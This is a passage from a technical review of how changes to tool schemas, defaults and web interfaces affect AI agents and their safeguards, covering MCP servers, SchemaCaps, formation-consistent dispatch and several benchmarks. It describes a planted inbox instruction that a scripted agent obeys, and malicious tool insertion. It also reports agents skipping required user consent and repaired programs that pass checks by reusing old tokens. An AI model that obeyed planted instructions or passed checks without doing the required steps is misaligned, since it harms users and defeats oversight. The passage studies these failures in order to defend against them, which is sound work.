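The GitHub MCP server lets an AI agent work with code repositories on GitHub. Its `create_repository` tool requires only a name. An optional field, `private`, controls whether other people can see the repository. If a call omits this field, version 1.4.0, released in June, creates a private repository (GitHub, 2026). The same call creates a public repository in version 1.3.0. Kim and Kang (2026) confirmed this in *When Valid Tool Calls Change Meaning* by running both versions and recording the requests each one sent.

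The new default is safer, so an ordinary upgrade reduces the risk. The danger is that a call written for version 1.4.0 may run on version 1.3.0, for example like this:

1. The agent's application fetches the tool definitions from a server running version 1.4.0.
2. The user asks for a private repository called "project-x". The language model reads that repositories are private by default, so it writes a call that contains only the name.
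3. The application shows the call to the user and waits for approval.
4. Meanwhile, the server's operator goes back to version 1.3.0, perhaps because of a bug.
5. The user approves, and the application sends the call. The call contains the tool's name and arguments, but nothing that identifies the version for which the model wrote it.
6. Version 1.3.0 accepts the call and creates a public repository.

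The safeguard in this example made the agent ask for approval, but the user approved a private repository and got a public one. A test that only checks whether the agent asked would count this as a success. Making the repository private afterwards won't help if someone has already copied the code.

A mismatch can also occur during a routine update, because large services run several copies of a server and often update them a few at a time. Kim and Kang put two copies of each version behind a load balancer, a program that distributes calls among copies, in this case at random. Whenever a call written for version 1.4.0 reached a copy of version 1.3.0, that copy requested a public repository. The problem disappeared when the load balancer kept each session on one copy. In another setup, a rollback replaced all four copies while calls were waiting, and every waiting call led to a request for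 a public repository.

An agent can avoid this problem by always sending `private: true`, which has the same effect in both versions. But the developer has to know in advance which fields matter. Kim and Kang also tried relying on instructions to the model. Its calls contained safe explicit values, but nine of the 16 completed calls reached a different version from the one whose definition the model had seen. Any other difference between the versions could still have affected those nine calls.

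### Similar changes in other tools

Kim and Kang found comparable differences in three other published MCP servers. Bytebase's DBHub lets an agent search and query a database, the Azure server manages resources on Microsoft's cloud, and the reference Git server works with the version-control program Git.

| Server | What the call does | Older version | Newer version | Relevant tool definition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
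| GitHub | creates a repository without setting `private` | makes it public | makes it private | changed |
| Azure | creates a Redis data store without setting network access | allows access from the public internet | turns that access off | changed |
| Reference Git | passes a command option where Git expects a name | writes a file | rejects the call | same |
| DBHub | sends a statement that writes to the database in read-only mode | changes the database | rejects the call | same |

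The Azure server gained its network option in version 2.0.0-beta.32. The previous version always requested public access. Setting the option wouldn't reliably protect a call that reached the older version, because that version's code doesn't use it. Kim and Kang tried the call with 30 resource names, and each time the older version requested public access and the newer one did not.

A program that compares tool definitions could detect a change in the GitHub and Azure cases, but not in the other two. DBHub 0.22.2 and 0.22.6 have the same definition for the relevant tool, yet 0.22.2 let a statement change the database in read-only mode, while 0.22.6 rejected it in all five trials. A developer who tested an agent on 0.22.6 could reasonably conclude that read-only mode prevents such changes. A rollback to 0.22.2 would make that conclusion false without changing anything the agent or its safeguard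 can read.

A call's effect can also depend on the session in which it runs. In a test with the agent software OpenClaw, a model requested a list of tasks in a session that had none. After a reconnection to a different session, the same call returned that session's task in all three trials. Reading the wrong list does little damage, but a call to delete every task in the current session could delete the wrong tasks in the same way.

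### Twelve calls that waited for approval

Kim and Kang then tested whether a commercial model and agent application would let a call run after its default recipient had changed. They used GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, with an artificial tool that acted on one of two local recipients. The first version of the tool used a safe recipient if the call didn't specify one. The model wrote a call with no arguments. While Codex waited for permission to run it, the researchers changed the default to a protected recipient, and the server sent a notification that its tool list had changed.

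Codex did not change the arguments. All 12 held calls, across four ways of updating the tool, reached the protected recipient. In six control runs with a stable or compatible tool, the calls had their original effect. Two runs with a strict check stopped without acting on either recipient.

A notification protects a waiting call only if the application uses it to recheck that call. The researchers timed every change to fall within the wait, so the result doesn't show how often that happens in practice.

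Suppose an agent makes 1,000 purchases a month, each of which needs a person's approval, and the service changes a relevant default once a month. If each call waits 10 minutes for approval, about 0.2 calls on average will be waiting when the default changes, or roughly one affected purchase every four months. If each call waits eight hours, as it might overnight, about 11 will be waiting. Asking a person therefore adds some risk, which grows with the time the person takes to answer. These numbers would be higher if copies of the service ran different versions side by side.

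### Which waiting calls can still run?

The simplest protection is exact pinning, which allows a call to run only on the API version the model wrote it for. Once the operator withdraws that version, the call fails, and the agent must write a new call and get it approved. This is safe, but it also stops calls whose effect hasn't changed.

Kim and Kang compared four policies on six calls that the model had written and the host had approved under GitHub's version 1.4.0. Three of the calls set `private: true` and three left the field out. The researchers then withdrew version 1.4.0, leaving only 1.3.0.

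| Policy | Calls with `private: true` completed | Calls without the field completed | Public effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact pinning | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 0 |
| Reject the other version for all calls | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 0 |
| Approve the other version for all calls | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 3 |
| Kim and Kang's method | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 0 |

Version 1.3.0 is safe for one call and unsafe for another, so a single decision about the whole version is too coarse here. But the six calls are only two distinct calls, made three times each, on a change the researchers already understood. They show that the method can distinguish between these two calls, but they can't provide an error rate for other tools.

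### How formation-consistent dispatch works

The method, formation-consistent dispatch, decides in advance which versions may carry out each call. "Formation" is the moment when the model writes the call.

Before an operator puts a new version into use, a program analyses its source code using a profile that a person has written and reviewed for one tool. The profile describes the part of the code that turns the tool's arguments into an effect. For `create_repository`, the analysis finds the default for `private` and produces a rule that uses the value in the call if there is one, and the default otherwise.

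When the model writes a call, the application stores it with the tool definition and the exact version behind that definition. It also records what the call may do, such as create a private repository called "project-x". The system then applies the rule for a possible replacement version to the call. If every predicted effect is permitted, the system records that version as the call's only permitted successor.

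The call runs on its original version while that version is available. It can move to the successor only after the original has been shut down and all earlier calls to it have been resolved, so that the successor doesn't act while the original may still be acting. Just before the call takes effect, a final check confirms that the right version, with the right configuration, will carry it out.

No one can add a successor, even a safe one, after the call is formed. In one test, the call completed in all three trials when the successor had been recorded at formation. When the researchers supplied the same certificate afterward, the old call never ran, but a newly written call did. This strictness makes sense if the approval covered a particular version and configuration. If the user cares only about the effect, Kim and Kang accept that a developer might allow any future version with the same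 effect.

### What the method has to trust

The safety argument for a replacement version has two steps:

actual effects ⊆ predicted effects ⊆ permitted effects

The symbol ⊆ means that everything in the set on its left is also in the set on its right. The software checks the second step. The first step is an assumption, because it depends on whether the profile's author understood the code and included every relevant effect. If the prediction leaves out an effect, the system can approve a harmful call even when its check works correctly.

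The operator must also list everything outside the code that can change what a call does, including configuration, feature flags and the services that the tool calls. If the list omits a setting, the system won't treat a change to that setting as a new version. The method also assumes that the application, the gateway that forwards calls and the registry of versions are trustworthy, and that no call can bypass the final check. Under these assumptions, it can withstand an attacker who controls which copy of a server receives a call but can't forge the system's credentials.

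These requirements suit a company that runs its own MCP servers. A developer whose agent calls another company's remote API usually can't analyse the code behind it or add a final check, so the provider would have to cooperate.

Each tool also needs a profile, and Kim and Kang wrote four. These handled 29 of 32 official releases without changes. The other three, all from DBHub, had a different code structure, and the system referred them for human review. The researchers chose releases around known changes in behaviour, so 29 of 32 isn't an estimate of the success rate for software in general.

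Speed is a smaller obstacle. On a cluster of three virtual machines, the full set of checks typically added about 10 milliseconds to a call when calls came one at a time. With 32 calls at once, the system handled 63% as many calls per second as an unprotected one.

### When a compatible update gives an agent more authority

Kim and Kang's method protects a single call between approval and execution. But many users approve a tool once and let the agent keep calling it, so a later update to the tool can change what that approval allows. *SchemaCaps* (Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee, 2026) addresses this problem by comparing the tool's old and new schemas.

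One of their examples is Desktop Commander, a server that lets an agent run commands on a computer. In version 0.1.34, its `execute_command` tool accepted two fields, the command and a time limit, and rejected any others. Version 0.1.35 added an optional field called `shell`, which can contain any text and selects the program that interprets the command. Every old call remains valid. But a safeguard that inspects the command was designed for one interpreter, and the same text may do something different in another.

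Under the usual definition, an update is compatible if the new version accepts every call that the old one did:

old accepted calls ⊆ new accepted calls

Ameur and colleagues add a second condition, non-amplification. It concerns only fields that carry authority, meaning fields that can determine what an action affects, where data goes, whose account the agent uses or how a command runs. An update is non-amplifying if these fields can't take any new values or combinations of values:

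new authority values ⊆ old authority values

An update is compatible if calls that used to work still do, and non-amplifying if it adds no authority. In Desktop Commander, `shell` had to be absent before the update. Afterwards it could be absent or contain any text, so the update is compatible but amplifying.

The following illustrative changes show all four combinations:

| Change to a tool | Compatible? | Non-amplifying? |
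|---|---|---|
| A search tool accepts a larger number of results per page | yes | yes, if the number carries no authority |
| A command tool gains an optional `shell` field | yes | no |
| An email tool restricts recipients to company addresses | no | yes |
| A payment tool gains a required `account` field | no | no |

The comparison uses the value that would take effect. If a call leaves out a field, the comparison uses the default declared in the schema, or "server decides" if the schema declares none. A new declared default therefore counts as amplification even if the list of allowed values stays the same. An update that makes the tool accept fields its schema doesn't name also counts, because a safeguard's author can't write rules for unknown fields.

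### How SchemaCaps handles an update

A proxy program sits between the agent and the MCP server. When the server publishes a new schema, the proxy checks whether any field could take a new value. If none could, the user's approval carries over. If one could, or if the proxy can't tell, it hides the tool from the model and blocks calls to it until the user approves the new version. Some uncertain cases are unavoidable because no program can compare every possible pair of schemas.

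By default, the proxy treats every field as carrying authority. This leads to needless questions about fields such as page size, but a server can't evade the check by giving a dangerous field a harmless name. A developer can reduce the number of questions by listing the fields that carry no authority, but a mistake in that list would let through a change that widens a call's authority.

Schema comparisons are easy to get wrong. Ameur and colleagues generated 600 artificial changes for which they could calculate the right answer, and 330 of these were amplifying. An earlier version of their rule silently accepted 27 of the 330. For example, it did not account for the fact that removing a required field can let the server choose the value. The corrected rule accepted none of the 330.

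### How often compatible updates widen a field

Ameur and colleagues applied the rule to 604 releases of 39 public MCP servers, published between January 2025 and September 2026. They compared each release with the next and found 1,197 changes to tool schemas, counting each changed tool separately. Of these, 580 were compatible, and 412 of those (71%) widened at least one field or allowed undeclared fields.

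Most of the 412 changes are probably unimportant for a safeguard, because the count includes fields such as page size. To find the more serious changes, the researchers searched for field names that suggest authority. The search flagged 84 changes. They then labelled a sample of fields by hand without seeing the program's output. The labelling confirmed 66 of the 84 and found 10 that the search had missed, so at least 76 of the compatible changes (13%) added or widened a field that carries authority. The researchers did the labelling themselves and looked for missed cases only among added fields.

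All 84 flagged changes came from six of the 39 servers, and two servers accounted for 62 of them. One of those two, a server for automating mobile devices, added two fields for local file paths to 37 of its tools. None of the 84 changes came from the official reference servers. The 39 servers were official or popular ones rather than a random sample, so the 13% can't be applied to MCP servers in general.

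### How many times each rule would ask the user

A stricter rule catches more changes but interrupts the user more often. The table shows how many new approvals each rule would have required for existing tools in the 604 releases.

| Rule | When it asks again | Approvals | Compatible widenings it accepts silently |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pin the whole tool definition | anything changes, including descriptions | 2,004 | 0 |
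| Pin the schema | the schema changes | 1,197 | 0 |
| SchemaCaps, with every field treated as carrying authority | a field may gain a value | 645 | 0 |
| Compatibility | an old call may fail | 617 | 412 |

SchemaCaps and the compatibility rule prompt the user almost equally often, but for different changes. The compatibility rule prompts the user when an update removes something, but not for any of the 412 widenings. SchemaCaps prompts the user for all 412. It silently accepts 323 updates that break some old calls, which may cause errors but give the agent no new values and so don't add authority.

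Using field names to decide which fields carry authority would have cut the number of approvals to 413. But a quarter of the fields this method flagged carried no authority, and it missed at least 40% of the fields that did.

Even 645 approvals may be too many. The third-party servers in the study accounted for 605 of them, or about two a month for each server. Under any of the rules, users would also have had to answer questions about 907 new tools. Ameur and colleagues warn that so many questions could encourage users to approve without reading. Anthropic's experiment with permission prompts, described in the first section, showed that this danger is real. Ameur and colleagues haven't tested which questions users would find useful.

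In September 2026, Ameur and colleagues examined eight MCP applications, development libraries and scanners, and found none that requires a new approval when an approved tool's schema widens, though they couldn't determine what happens in two of them, Claude Desktop and Cursor. The code editor VS Code ties an approval to the tool's name, so the approval remains valid when the schema changes. Vercel's development library can check for changed tools, but the developer has to switch the check on.

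### Changed defaults at Amazon and Stripe

Only one of the 580 compatible changes in the SchemaCaps study involved a new default declared in the schema. But providers of larger APIs also announce new defaults in their changelogs, and some of these defaults make an agent's actions safer.

Amazon S3 stores files in containers called buckets. *Heads-Up*, from Amazon's cloud business, AWS, describes two new defaults for buckets created through its API and other developer tools. AWS now blocks public access to each new bucket and disables access control lists, an older way of granting access. New buckets were already private, so the immediate effect is small. But a program that later tries to make the bucket public, even by mistake, now needs two calls instead of one. It must first remove the block, which requires a separate permission, or AWS rejects the attempt with the error "403 Access Denied".

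According to AWS (2023), the rollout began on 5 April 2023 and had reached every region by 28 April, so for about three weeks the same call could have different effects in different regions.

A safer default can still make a safeguard's test misleading. Suppose a developer counts the buckets that end up public to measure how often an agent makes one public without asking. After the S3 change, that count could fall to zero even if the safeguard had stopped working, because AWS now rejects the call. An agent with enough permission might then remove the block and try again, which the old test never covered.

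Other new defaults let a call do more. A program that collects a payment through Stripe creates an object called a PaymentIntent. According to Stripe's *Enables automatic payment methods by default for PaymentIntents and SetupIntents* (2023), Stripe used to accept only cards if the program didn't specify how customers may pay, but it now uses the payment methods that the business has configured in its online dashboard. Someone at the business who switches on another method there can therefore change which payment methods an agent's call accepts, even though the agent's code, the call and the API version stay the same.

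Stripe also changed its default capture method, which determines how it takes the money after a customer's bank has authorised a payment. *Makes automatic async the default capture method for PaymentIntents when not specified* (2024) describes the new default, asynchronous capture, which can finish after Stripe has answered the API call. A safeguard or test that reads the payment record immediately could therefore find it incomplete. Stripe's *2024-04-10 release* (2024) labels this change as breaking, whereas Rapyd, the payments company discussed in the previous section, generally counts a new default as nonbreaking. A developer who reads only notices of breaking changes would see Stripe's new default but miss a similar one from Rapyd.

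### Changes behind an identical schema

SchemaCaps can detect a new default only if the provider declares it in the schema's field for defaults. Many defaults exist only in the server's code or configuration, and others appear in a tool's description, as in GitHub's documentation for `create_repository`. If only the description in a tool definition changes, SchemaCaps keeps the existing approval. Pinning the whole definition would detect the edit, but it would have required 807 more approvals across the 604 releases for changes to descriptions or titles alone.

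Comparing schemas cannot detect a change made only in the code. Ameur and colleagues demonstrated this with a test server whose behaviour changed while its tool definition stayed the same. A scripted agent then followed a malicious instruction planted in its inbox and carried out a harmful action, which succeeded under every rule they tested, including pinning. DBHub's read-only mode is a real example, since its schema did not show whether the mode worked.

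Formation-consistent dispatch can catch some of these changes by analysing the code, but only where the code is available and a profile covers the relevant part. For a remote service, a developer usually has neither the code nor a profile. Unless the provider gives notice of a change, the developer has to observe what the call does, for example with a behavioural probe, which is a harmless trial call whose result is known in advance.

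The experiment by Chen and colleagues covered only read-only tools, so we don't know how often tools that pay, send or delete change in this way.

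## How much worse do agents perform when interfaces change?

Estimates of the loss range from almost none to more than half of an agent's successes, depending on the model, its training and the kind of change. Most of these experiments change how a page or tool appears to the agent but not what it does, then measure how well the agent still does its tasks. Because they tested agents rather than safeguards, using them to judge safety requires a further inference, which often fails.

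### The same tasks on six versions of a website

In *TIMEWARP*, Ishmam and Marino (2026) built an encyclopedia, a news site and a shop, each in six versions that imitate different eras of the web. Some early versions have a search box at the bottom of the page. Version 5 resembles a current site, with icons instead of labels, and its shop has pop-up advertisements. The content and the 231 goals are the same in every version, so any real difference in success between versions comes from the interface.

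People completed 97.1% of the tasks on every version. The agents, all based on small open models, did far worse. When Qwen-3 VL 8B worked from screenshots with a numbered label on each element it could use, its success rate ranged from 2.6% on the oldest version to 21.4% on the fourth, a spread of 18.8 percentage points. When it read the page as text, the spread was 7.4 points with HTML and 8.1 with the accessibility tree.

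Some of the spread is due to chance. The test set has 103 goals, and each agent tried them three times per version. A model that succeeded 23% of the time on every version could still show a gap of about 6 points between its best and worst results. The spreads with text are so small that they are only weak evidence that the version mattered, but chance can't explain the 18.8-point spread.

Screenshots don't make every model this fragile. Gemma-3 12B had a spread of 7.4 points with marked screenshots and about 7 with text. A small spread doesn't always mean an agent copes well with change. Qwen-3 VL 8B varied by only one point with unmarked screenshots because it failed almost every task on every version.

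### Training on a single version

Ishmam and Marino also trained models to imitate successful runs by a stronger agent. The table shows how often one of these models, the text-only Qwen-3 4B, succeeded on each version after training.

| Training | v1 | v2 | v3 | v4 | v5 | v6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22.0% | 18.4% | 19.4% | 20.7% | 18.8% | 23.0% |
| Version 1 only | 23.0% | 19.1% | 16.5% | 15.2% | 9.7% | 12.9% |
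| Versions 1 to 5 | 31.7% | 30.4% | 31.7% | 31.3% | 31.0% | 29.7% |

Training on version 1, the oldest, barely improved the model's success rate on that version and halved it on version 5. A developer who tested this model only on version 1 would have missed the drop. Training on five versions improved success on all six, including the one left out of training, though some of that gain may come from having about five times as many examples.

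How agents are trained also seems to matter. *Can Agents Generalize to the Open World?* (2026) tested agents on renamed tools, such as "search_map_coordinates", which became "lookup_location_latlong". Agents that learned by imitating examples relied more on the old names as training went on, while agents that learned from rewards for success had steadier accuracy.

Neither result measures how much worse the large commercial models behind most agents perform when interfaces change. But many safeguards use small trained classifiers, and a classifier trained on one version of a site could come to depend on that version in the same way.

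### Simulated updates to 123 tool servers

Liu and colleagues tested larger models on changing MCP tools, after first studying how real servers had changed. Over twelve weeks, the share of 1,869 remote servers that worked fell from 72.7% to 52.0%. In the published code, developers had modified or deprecated more than half of the initial tools, and the average number of tools, number of parameters and length of descriptions had all grown.

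Many old versions no longer ran, so the researchers simulated updates. They derived 11 kinds of change from the histories, such as adding a tool, adding an optional parameter or rewriting a description. Claude Opus 4.5 then edited the source code of 123 servers, making one kind of change per round while preserving what the tools could already do. Another model, DeepSeek-Chat, wrote test cases to check that the edited tools worked.

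Agents attempted 201 tasks on the original servers and again after three and five rounds of changes. DeepSeek-Chat graded each run from 1 to 10 on how well it fulfilled its task. The model's rankings agreed fairly well with those of three human experts.

| Model | Original servers | After five rounds | Change in score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 7.23 | 6.24 | −13.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 7.22 | 6.18 | −14.4% |
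| Claude Opus 4.6 | 7.15 | 6.77 | −5.3% |
| GPT-5.1 | 6.28 | 5.32 | −15.3% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 5.05 | 5.16 | +2.2% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 3.84 | 3.93 | +2.3% |

GPT-5.4's 13.7% drop is a loss of about one point out of ten, not a 13.7% rise in failed tasks. The three best models scored almost the same on fixed tools, but Opus 4.6 lost far less than the other two when the tools changed, so a model's score on fixed tools doesn't predict how well it handles changed ones. Llama 3.3's score didn't drop, but it was already low.

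Planning errors and misreadings of a tool's output each rose by roughly 35%, but the agents didn't make many more invalid calls or choose the wrong tool much more often. A check on the format of each call would therefore miss most of the extra mistakes.

Liu and colleagues also ran 86 tasks on real old versions of 50 servers. GPT-5.4 scored 12.3% lower than on the current versions, Sonnet 4.6 scored 11.7% lower and Opus 4.6 scored 4.1% lower. These results only partly support the simulation, because the comparison goes from current versions to older ones, and an old server may lack something that a task needs.

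Liu and colleagues didn't test the newer models that have since replaced all of these. The table gives little basis for predicting how the newer models would do, because losses didn't shrink steadily as scores rose. The benchmark also leaves out servers that require an API key, which probably excludes most tools that spend money or send messages.

### Why new tools do more harm than removed ones

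Adding a tool lowered the score by 0.96 points on average, and rewriting a tool's description lowered it by 0.81. Removing a tool lowered it by only 0.13, and removing parameters made almost no difference. These figures are approximate because Liu and colleagues divided the loss equally among the kinds of change when a server had changed in several ways.

Adding a tool gives the agent another plausible choice at every step, even when the old tool still works, while removing one leaves fewer choices. The simulated removals were also unusually mild, because the model that edited the code had to keep the task possible by moving the removed tool's essential functions into another tool. A real provider may just withdraw the function, as many of the API providers in earlier sections did.

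Chattopadhyay and colleagues found a similar pattern in the experiment described in an earlier section. On 300 dialogues, adding one similar tool lowered a small model's accuracy by 4.7 percentage points. Outdated examples in the descriptions lowered it by 1.3 points, and renamed fields lowered it by 0.7.

The two studies reached different results on descriptions, probably because their tasks differ. Chattopadhyay and colleagues scored a single call, while the tasks in MCPEvol-Bench took more than four calls on average, so a new description could change the whole plan. In one of those tasks, an agent had to find morning trains from Beijing to Shanghai. At first it searched by city and found all the trains. An update then added a note to the ticket tool's description that another tool could look up station codes. The agent looked up the codes, searched between just one station in each city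 and missed the other trains. Its score fell from 10 to 5, although every call was valid.

### Repairing calls that no longer fit

Some of the lost accuracy is easy to recover. SchemaShield-Lite, the method that Chattopadhyay and colleagues propose, needs no retraining and works as follows:

1. The model writes a call using the changed tool definitions.
2. A validator checks the tool's name, the required fields and the structure of the arguments.
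3. If the call doesn't name a tool, the model chooses again from the tools it can see.
4. If the call is still invalid, the model receives the task, the current tool definition, its own call and a list of the errors, and writes one corrected call.

On 200 tasks from the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, a common test of tool use, the small open model Qwen3.5-9B had an accuracy of 0.580 with the changed tools. Repair raised it to 0.805. On the 300 dialogues, accuracy rose from 0.717 to 0.813. Simply asking the model again helped very little, so most of the improvement seems to come from the list of errors.

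GPT-4o-mini, a stronger model, had less to gain from repair because its score fell only from 0.865 to 0.840 when the tools changed. Repair raised it to 0.860. Llama 4 Scout gained only three percentage points from repair because it often failed to name a tool even on the second attempt.

The method works only if the validator detects the error. Among tasks that Qwen3.5-9B had solved before the change, the validator flagged all 45 new failures on the leaderboard tasks and 20 of the 22 on the dialogues. When tasks that the model had already failed before the change are included, the validator missed 11 of 84 wrong calls on the leaderboard tasks and 22 of 85 on the dialogues, because those calls were valid.

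The high detection rate depends on the design of the test. The researchers changed names, descriptions and the list of tools but kept the meaning of each tool fixed. When a field is renamed, a call that uses the old name no longer fits the schema. When a default changes, as in the GitHub example, the old call still fits the schema, so SchemaShield-Lite would have nothing to repair.

### Repairs that run cleanly and are still wrong

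*Accepted but Wrong* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) studied changes in software behavior. In the study, models repaired short programs after upgrades to the programming language Python, the JavaScript runtime Node.js and the database SQLite. In one case, the default size of a memory buffer in Node.js had grown eightfold, so a program split up its uploads differently but raised no error.

The researchers wrote 73 tasks based on 60 documented changes. For each task, they listed every repair that a model could assemble from a set of code fragments, ran them all, and counted how many wrong repairs a given check would accept. The first row below comes from an earlier study of theirs with 33 tasks, so it is only roughly comparable with the other rows.

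| What the check requires | Wrong repairs it accepts |
|---|---|
| The program runs and its output has the right form | 80% |
| The output also meets the task's requirements on typical inputs | 41.0% |
| The same, plus one input chosen to exercise the documented change | 6.5% |

The check in the first row is the closest to SchemaShield-Lite's validator, since both test form. The percentages depend on which wrong repairs are possible. With a larger set of fragments, the check on typical inputs accepted 27.8% of wrong repairs, and adding the extra input reduced this to 4.5%.

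In another experiment, models wrote whole programs themselves. GPT-5.6-luna, a low-cost commercial model and the newest in any of these experiments, made few mistakes, but they were hard to catch. Of its 199 programs that ran cleanly, 23 were wrong. The check on typical inputs accepted an average of 71% of these wrong programs, and the check with the extra input still accepted 48%. These rates are very uncertain because the wrong programs involved only nine of the documented changes.

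These repairs were to code, not to an agent's tool calls. A smaller exercise by the same researchers comes closer to an agent's work, because the repaired programs called web APIs. Three repaired programs passed a check that the main request succeeded and returned the expected fields. A stricter validator rejected all three because they reused an old access token, which the simulated server accepted, instead of logging in again as the task required. An agent that skips a required confirmation could similarly pass a test of task success.

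### Why task success is a poor guide to safety

When an interface change lowers an agent's task success, the agent might do more harm, less harm or the same amount. It can't buy the wrong thing if it gets stuck before the payment page, but it might if it looks for a way around the obstacle.

*Benchmarking Web Agent Safety under E-commerce Deceptive Interfaces* (2026) reports that GPT-5.1 closed a banner that was in its way and carried on in three or four of 45 tasks, depending on its instructions. According to the study, this kind of recovery can raise task success while the agent overlooks a hidden change, such as a higher price.

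An unchanged success rate isn't reassuring either. *Before Acting, Change the State* (2026) points out that an action can be the right step for the task and still have a consequence the user didn't authorise, because of a selected option or a saved setting. For example, if a shop starts to preselect a monthly subscription at checkout, an agent could buy the right coffee and pass the test while also signing the user up for a subscription they didn't want.

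Some scoring rules can't detect such extras at all. *Δτ-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on successive versions of a set of tools, compares the changes an agent made to a database with those the task required. The agent succeeds if:

required changes ⊆ actual changes

An agent that cancels the right order and also deletes the customer's account meets this condition. A safety test needs a second one:

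actual changes ⊆ permitted changes

Automatically repairing invalid calls adds another risk, because a repaired call can have consequences that the safeguard never checked. Suppose a deletion tool gains a required field that determines whether the deletion is permanent. The old call is now invalid, so a repair program prompts the model to fill in the field, and the model enters "permanent". The call succeeds and the agent completes its task, but the safeguard may have checked only the original call, or been tested only when every deletion was recoverable. A developer who uses automatic repair should therefore run the safeguard on the repaired call. Chattopadhyay and colleagues also say that repair could hide an attack in which someone inserts a malicious tool into the agent's tool list, and they recommend checking where new tools come from.

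### Counting only the tasks completed within the rules

Levy and colleagues offer a better measure in ST-WebAgentBench, called completion under policy. Each of the benchmark's 375 tasks comes with rules, such as asking the user before creating a group or never deleting a record. Completion under policy is the share of tasks that an agent finishes without breaking any rules.

The three agents tested completed an average of 24.3% of tasks, but only 15.0% within the rules, so about 38% of the completed tasks involved at least one violation. The agent that completed the most tasks, Agent Workflow Memory, failed 37 times to get the user's consent when required. WorkArena Legacy, which completed somewhat fewer, failed to do so four times. All three agents used GPT-4o, so the rates are out of date, but they show that the agent with the best task score isn't necessarily the safest.

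Even this measure can't distinguish an agent that has become useless from one that has become dangerous. The table gives invented results for 100 attempted purchases in which the agent must ask before paying.

| | Purchases completed | Paid without asking | Completed within the rules | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original shop | 90 | 1 | 89 | 1% |
| New login window stops most runs | 40 | 0 | 40 | 0% |
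| Agent finds an unguarded one-click button | 90 | 54 | 36 | 60% |

The completion rate alone hides the harm caused by the one-click button. The rate of completion within the rules falls by about the same amount in both redesigns, so it does not show that only the one-click button leads to unapproved payments. Testers also need the miss rate, which should include failed runs because an agent can buy the wrong product without asking and never complete its task.

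ST-WebAgentBench does not vary its applications, even though Levy and colleagues call for benchmarks that cover application drift. Some of its scoring would also need rewriting to work across versions. In one task, the agent must ask before it clicks "Create group", and the scoring program checks the agent's message for those words. If the button were renamed "New team", the program could mark an agent that asked properly as breaking the rule.

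A test across interface versions would have to score what happened rather than the text on the button. Testers could start with the shop that Ishmam and Marino built, which has six interfaces for the same products and generates a unique code whenever an order goes through. They could then check whether the agent asked the user before that code appeared.

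## Do safeguards that judge intent survive change better than rules tied to the interface?

A safeguard that judges what an action would do should be less affected by a renamed button than a rule that looks for the old name. Experiments partly support this. When researchers rewrote the same action in another format, large general-purpose models hardly changed their verdicts, but most small specialised models changed theirs. Neither kind of safeguard can detect that an action has a new effect if everything it reads stays the same.

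A surface-level rule, such as "ask before any click on 'Place order'", takes very little compute and always gives the same result. A developer can read it and know exactly what it covers. But it stops working when a shop changes the button's label, just as a test script's locator does.

An intent-level safeguard is usually a language model that reads the page, the proposed action and often the user's request. It may recognise "Buy now" as a purchase even if the developer never listed that label. But it is slower than a rule tied to the interface, it can misjudge, and a developer can't list in advance everything it will stop. Like those rules, it relies on labels and descriptions, because it infers an action's effect from what the provider has written.

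### Both safeguards at the checkout

| Change to the shop | Rule that looks for "Place order" | Safeguard that judges intent |
|---|---|---|
| "Place order" becomes "Buy now" | doesn't ask | probably asks |
| A one-click button called "Get it today" appears | doesn't ask | asks if it infers that the click pays |
| "Place order" now opens a summary with a final "Confirm" button | asks too early, then misses "Confirm" | may wait for "Confirm" |
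| "Checkout" starts charging the stored card but looks the same | doesn't ask | doesn't ask |

Suppose the rule misses 1% of purchases through the old checkout and all purchases through a new button, while a model misses 4% of purchases through either one. These rates are invented. The table shows how many of 1,000 monthly purchases would go through without a question.

| Share of purchases through the new button | Rule | Model | Both, asking if either objects |
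|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10 | 40 | 0.4 |
| 3% | 40 | 40 | 1.6 |
| 20% | 208 | 40 | 8 |

The rule is better on the unchanged shop, but the model overtakes it once a small share *s* of purchases has moved to the new button:

*s* = (model's miss rate − rule's miss rate) / (1 − rule's miss rate) = (0.04 − 0.01) / (1 − 0.01) = 3%

Using both safeguards gives the fewest misses in every row, though the last column is based on the optimistic assumption that they fail independently on the old checkout. Using both also produces the false alarms of each. The comparison depends on the model's miss rate staying at 4% on a button that is new to it.

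### How well models judge unfamiliar websites

Zheng and colleagues' WebGuard dataset is the closest test of that assumption on web pages. It has 4,939 labelled actions from 193 websites. Trained annotators spent up to an hour on each site looking for actions that change something. They rated an action safe if it had no lasting effect, low-risk if its effect was minor and reversible, and high-risk if its effect was serious or irreversible, as with posting a public review or deleting an account.

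The annotators carried out an action only when they couldn't judge its risk any other way, so some labels were inferred from the page without observing the action's effect.

The table shows the share of high-risk actions caught by Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the small classifier from the first section, before and after training on WebGuard. It also shows the share caught by GPT-4o, which had no special training. The GPT-4o figures are the better of two runs, one with text and one with screenshots.

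| Source of the test actions | Small model, untrained | Small model, trained | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| New actions on the training sites | 20.2% | 83.2% | 42.0% |
| New sites in familiar categories | 21.1% | 90.2% | 54.5% |
| New sites in two unfamiliar categories | 22.3% | 66.8% | 41.3% |
| Little-visited sites | 14.0% | 86.0% | 44.0% |

The trained model caught far more than GPT-4o everywhere, but it lost much of its advantage in the unfamiliar categories, where GPT-4o did about as well as on the training sites. A trained safeguard can thus be the better choice even if its test results transfer less well. The figure for little-visited sites is less certain than the others because that test had only 143 actions.

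Models that reasoned before answering, such as OpenAI's o3, were more accurate overall but tended to underrate high-risk actions. GPT-4o and o3 are now as out of date as the classifier.

The trained models also had trouble judging intent. Zheng and colleagues found that the models often rated intermediate steps, such as filling in a field of a US passport application, as high-risk, although nothing happens until the applicant clicks "Submit". A shop that spreads its checkout over more pages could therefore cause more false alarms even if its final button stays the same.

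### ToolRosetta: the same action in another format

Different websites differ in many ways at once. Demirkiran and Ernstberger (2026), in *TOOLROSETTA*, changed only one thing: how an agent writes its action. Most safeguard tests use JSON, a format of named fields. Coding agents often write the same action as Python code or as a command for the shell, the text interface for running programs. A hotel booking could take any of these forms:

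```
JSON:    reserve_hotel   {"hotel": "Riverside"}
Python:  execute_python  {"code": "reserve_hotel(hotel='Riverside')"}
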